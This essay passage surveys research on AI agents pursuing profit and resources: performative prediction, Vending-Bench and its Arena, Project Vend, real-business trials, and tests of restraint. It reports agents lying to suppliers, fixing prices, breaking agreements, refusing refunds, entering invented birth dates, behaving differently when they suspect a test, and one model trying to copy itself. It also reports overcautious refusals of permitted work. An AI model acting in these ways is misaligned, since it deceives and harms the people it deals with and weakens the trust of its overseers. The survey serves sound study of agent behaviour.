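Artificial data also has limits. Ilia Shumailov and co-authors (2024) found that when each new model learns only from the previous model's output, rare cases disappear first and then quality collapses. Later work suggests that continuing to train on the original human data as well can prevent this. Users' chats are most likely to be irreplaceable as a source of rare cases, because no expert would think of every strange request that a billion people make.

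Anthropic's history is the best available hint of how much chats matter. It built some of the leading models while leaving most consumer conversations out of its training data, so a company could reach the front of the field by 2025 without them. It then asked users for them, saying they would help improve safety and skills such as coding and reasoning. Its models have improved greatly since, but its methods have also improved and its supply of computing power has grown. Anthropic could measure what the chats contributed by training two otherwise identical models, one with them and one without, but no assistant company has published such a comparison.

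## Tests of AI agents given profit goals

A company that would profit from more conversations and more chips may still sell a model that doesn't tend to seek either. Pretraining scores a model only on how well it predicts text that engineers have already chosen, not on anything that would lead the company to collect more.

Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to acquire extra resources when they help with its task. Suppose a developer trains an agent to forecast a shop's sales and lets it buy additional data. Its forecasts score 80 points with the additional data and 70 without, so training leads it to buy data more often. If the developer deducts 15 points for each purchase, buying data lowers the score to 65, and training discourages it. Even without the deduction, the agent may learn only to buy data for sales forecasts, which is much narrower than the general pursuit of resources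 that the instrumental convergence thesis predicts.

A company can also write a goal into an agent's instructions. If the operator tells an agent to maximize a bank balance, an agent that follows instructions well will try to accumulate money, whatever its training rewarded. The operator can remove the goal by changing a sentence in the instructions. Most tests of agents in business use instructions like this, so they are better evidence of how agents pursue an assigned goal than of which goals they would pursue without being told to.

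### Changing people to predict them better

Ranking and recommendation systems can reduce their errors without extra data by influencing the people whose behaviour they predict. Zuboff thinks companies do this on purpose, but it could also happen without anyone planning it.

Suppose a map app predicts which of two restaurants visitors to a small town will choose, and lists its prediction first. 70% of visitors choose the Italian restaurant when it is listed first, and 80% choose the Greek one when it is. If the app initially predicts Italian, it is wrong 30% of the time. Its engineers retrain it on the latest records, in which most people eat Italian, so it keeps predicting Italian. Listing the Greek restaurant first would cut its errors to 20%, even though the app would have no more information about anyone's tastes.

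Juan Perdomo and co-authors set out a general theory of such cases in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average error on data from a fixed source. If predictions change what people do, the average error becomes

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from *D*(θ)

Here ℓ is the error on a single record *z*, and *D*(θ) is the distribution of records that results from using the model with parameters θ. Because θ affects both, a model can have a low error by fitting the data closely or by making the data easier to fit. Perdomo and co-authors proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people respond weakly enough to the predictions and the error function is well behaved. That model is the best one for the data it produces, like the app that keeps listing the Italian restaurant, but another model might make fewer errors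 if it were used instead.

Retraining alone would never lead the app to try the Greek restaurant first. But companies also compare versions of a model and keep the one with the best results, and this selection could lead it to do so. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger and co-authors tested a similar process in a simple game where one action lowered a learner's reward in the current round and raised it in the next. Learners trained only on the current round's reward had no incentive to take that action, but some began to take it when a second algorithm repeatedly copied the most successful learners. Moving learners between environments during training reduced the effect, because they no longer benefited from changes they had caused.

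*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measures how much a search engine could steer people. More than 80 people used a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and the researchers collected about 57,000 queries over five months. Moving Google's first result down one place reduced clicks on it by 42%, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. When the extension also added ads or shopping boxes above it, clicks fell by 66%. Clicks therefore depended on the order of the results as well as on what people already wanted.

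The researchers changed the order themselves, so the experiment does not show that Google's models have learned to steer people to make them more predictable. If a model did learn this, its owner would gain more from adding users and controlling what appears on the screen than from acquiring older records, because a platform's power to steer people depends on its reach.

### A year with a simulated vending machine

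The best-known tests of agents with a profit goal come from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes the first version, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine. It partly tested whether models could acquire capital, which many scenarios of dangerous AI require. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs in which it forgot orders, misread delivery dates or got sidetracked. Models rarely recovered from these errors.

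In *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of Andon Labs' test, an agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers online, bargains with them by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the vending machine's location. Some suppliers try to cheat it. It is told that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year.

The table gives average results over five or six runs. It also describes how agents behaved in the Arena, a version of the test in which several agents run competing vending machines at the same location. The descriptions come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

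| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers but rejected collusion about thirty times |

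The instructions set no limit on how much money to make, so an agent that keeps accumulating it until the last day is only following them. The agents could also have earned far more, since Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000.

Stock is a better test of excess because an agent gains nothing from drinks it can't sell. Some agents bought too little stock. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty. Opus 4.8 also sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It made these payments because it failed to recognise the scams, and they gave it no resources to use.

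More computation did not reliably bring in more money. Opus 4.8 did better at "High" reasoning effort than at "Max", which used about five times as many reasoning tokens. Andon Labs suspects that the extra reasoning filled the model's working memory, so it had to summarise its records more often and lost more information. A run cost $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. Astra earned $1,087 more than Sol, but that difference is about as large as the margin of error Andon Labs gives for Astra's average.

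### Lies, cartels and control over competitors

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number. Opus 5.5, for example, had been paying $1.35 for sodas and had been refused a discount to $1.00. It told a competing supplier that its current one charged $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price.

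Some agents also tried to gain control over their competitors. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 planned to make a rival depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the rival's prices. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that Opus 5 went into wholesaling without being told to and offered other operators bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. This is the closest the vending tests come to instrumental convergence, because the agents found for themselves that control over supplies would serve their goal. But wholesaling is also an ordinary way for a business to make money. To find out whether an agent would seek control for its own sake, Andon Labs would have to offer it control that did not raise its profit.

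Most of this conduct broke the law or ordinary standards of honesty, but not the agents' instructions. Opus 4.8 considered whether fixing prices was allowed, concluded that nothing in the simulation forbade it, and went ahead. The agents' promises to each other also did little to restrain them. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to sell drinks for at least $2.15 and then charged $2.14. The agents could complain to management, but management never intervened. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and the Chinese model Kimi K3 one.

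The results do not show that an agent has to cheat to earn a lot. GPT-6 Astra never lied and made the most money, while Fable 5 colluded more than Opus 4.8 and lost to it in the Arena. In separate simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Given the same goal, Anthropic's Opus 5 fixed prices in every Arena game, and its successor, Opus 5.5, did so in none. Training therefore seems to matter a great deal, although Andon Labs doesn't know what Anthropic changed.

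### Do the agents think it is a game?

Agents may behave worse in a simulation because they recognise it as one. Fable 5 considered not paying a refund "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude, apparently because it expected a penalty in the simulation. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had given ethical reasons for similar refusals.

Agents can also act more cautiously when they suspect they are being tested. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 remembered details from the paper about the benchmark and suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came twelfth. Its low balance is therefore poor evidence that it would seek only modest profits in a real business.

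The wording of an agent's instructions could affect its behavior as much as the setting does. The prompt for the Arena test of Claude Mythos Preview included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents, according to *Andon Labs*, a summary of that model's safety documentation. An agent that lies under such a threat might be honest if told only to make a reasonable profit. Andon Labs could measure this by running the same model with and without the threat, and with an explicit ban on lying and price-fixing.

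Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models in its own audits. Five days later, Andon Labs published much less favourable results. Both findings could be right if a profit goal and competitors bring out behaviour that Anthropic's audits seldom provoke. According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs argues that simulated misconduct is concerning even if the model knows it is simulated, because nobody has established that models can reliably tell tests from real work.

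### Businesses with real money

Testing agents in real businesses avoids part of this problem, though an agent may still suspect a test. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend by letting Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent gave away discounts and sold metal cubes below cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind, whereas an agent determined to accumulate money would have accepted the offer and made an $85 profit.

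The second phase went better, but IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) notes that the model, instructions, tools and roles all changed together, so nobody can tell which change helped. By August 2025, agents were running seven real machines with sales of more than $14,000, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Another machine went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked its agent into giving away the stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). These agents were so eager to please customers that they often failed to pursue their profit goals.

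Newer models also lost money in a test described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each devised and started five businesses, with $1,000 for each. The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
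|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

The agents' revenue and losses imply that they spent about $3,570 of their $15,000. Only the profit goal rewarded them for saving the other three-quarters. Andon Labs concluded that Astra came first because it had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. Astra's instructions, like those in the vending test, set no upper limit on profit, but it stopped spending when further purchases seemed unlikely to pay for themselves.

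Fable 5.2 was less careful. Its funeral-programme business made two sales worth $338 in total and lost $503, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, so it must have spent about $840. But new businesses often advertise at a loss, and 77 hours is little time to recover the cost.

The agents differed in how they treated limits. Astra read the 24-hour rule so literally that it turned away customers it could have served, and it refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Fable 5.2 would not enter a false birth date on a form. Neon entered invented birth dates twice and promised customers things it did not have. Unlike in the vending simulation, the stakes were real, so the belief that nobody could be harmed is a weaker excuse for Neon.

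### Tests in which taking more does not help

A task in which the balance can always grow is a poor test of whether an agent can stop. Other researchers have given models tasks in which taking more eventually stops helping or does harm. In some of the BioBlue tests, for example, the model must keep a quantity near a target, as a body does with its temperature. Others involve goods with diminishing returns. If each of two goods is worth the square root of its amount, 100 units of one are worth 10, but 50 units of each are together worth about 14, so the model should balance the two.

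The models usually understood the objectives and acted sensibly for many steps. Then some overshot the target or began to maximize one good and neglect the other, and they seldom recovered. The researchers compare this to a runaway optimizer, but language models also tend to continue patterns in the text before them. After a long series of similar actions, a model may be copying its earlier choices rather than trying to get more. Removing those choices from the text while still showing the model the current amounts would help to separate the two explanations. The first tests used small models from 2024, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

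*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) tested whether AI agents would limit their use of a shared resource. In one scenario, five agents fish a lake that holds 100 tons, and whatever they leave doubles each month, up to the original 100. If each takes 10 tons a month, the lake refills and each catches 120 tons in a year. Agents based on seven open-weight models, including Llama 3 and Mixtral, emptied the lake in the first month, so each caught only 20 tons. The strongest models did much better, but across the fishery and two similar scenarios, about a shared pasture and pollution, even the best model kept the resource going in just under 54% of its runs. An agent that expects the others to overfish has little reason to hold back, like a company whose competitors are all buying data. But prompting the agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did led to more restraint, so at least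 some of the overuse came from how they approached the problem.

InstrumentalEval (2025) tests more directly whether models choose means such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. It gives models written scenarios and uses another model to judge their answers. Models trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks chose such means more often than models trained mainly on human preferences, as we would expect if rewarding results teaches agents to value whatever helps achieve them. In one case, a model told to make money tried to copy itself. But some prompts urged the model to put its goal above everything else, so a model that describes a drastic plan may be playing the role the prompt suggests. The models also differed in ways other than their training method.

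*SimulCost* (2026) comes closest to testing whether an agent will buy more computing power than its task needs. Models choose settings for physics simulations, such as how finely to divide space, and must get a sufficiently accurate answer with little computation. Halving the spacing in three dimensions creates eight times as many cells, so the computation required grows quickly as the divisions get finer. Experts who read the models' reasoning found that some had a good enough answer early but kept looking for the best one, although the instructions warned that every attempt added to the total computation. Others chose much finer settings than the task required.

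These models used more computing power without getting closer to their stated goal, but they may have misjudged what counted as good enough. Other models made the opposite mistake and stopped at the first acceptable answer without looking for one that required less computing power. Limiting the number of attempts would prevent the endless searching, but the operator would also have to limit the computing power used in each attempt, because a model can waste a large amount on a single simulation.
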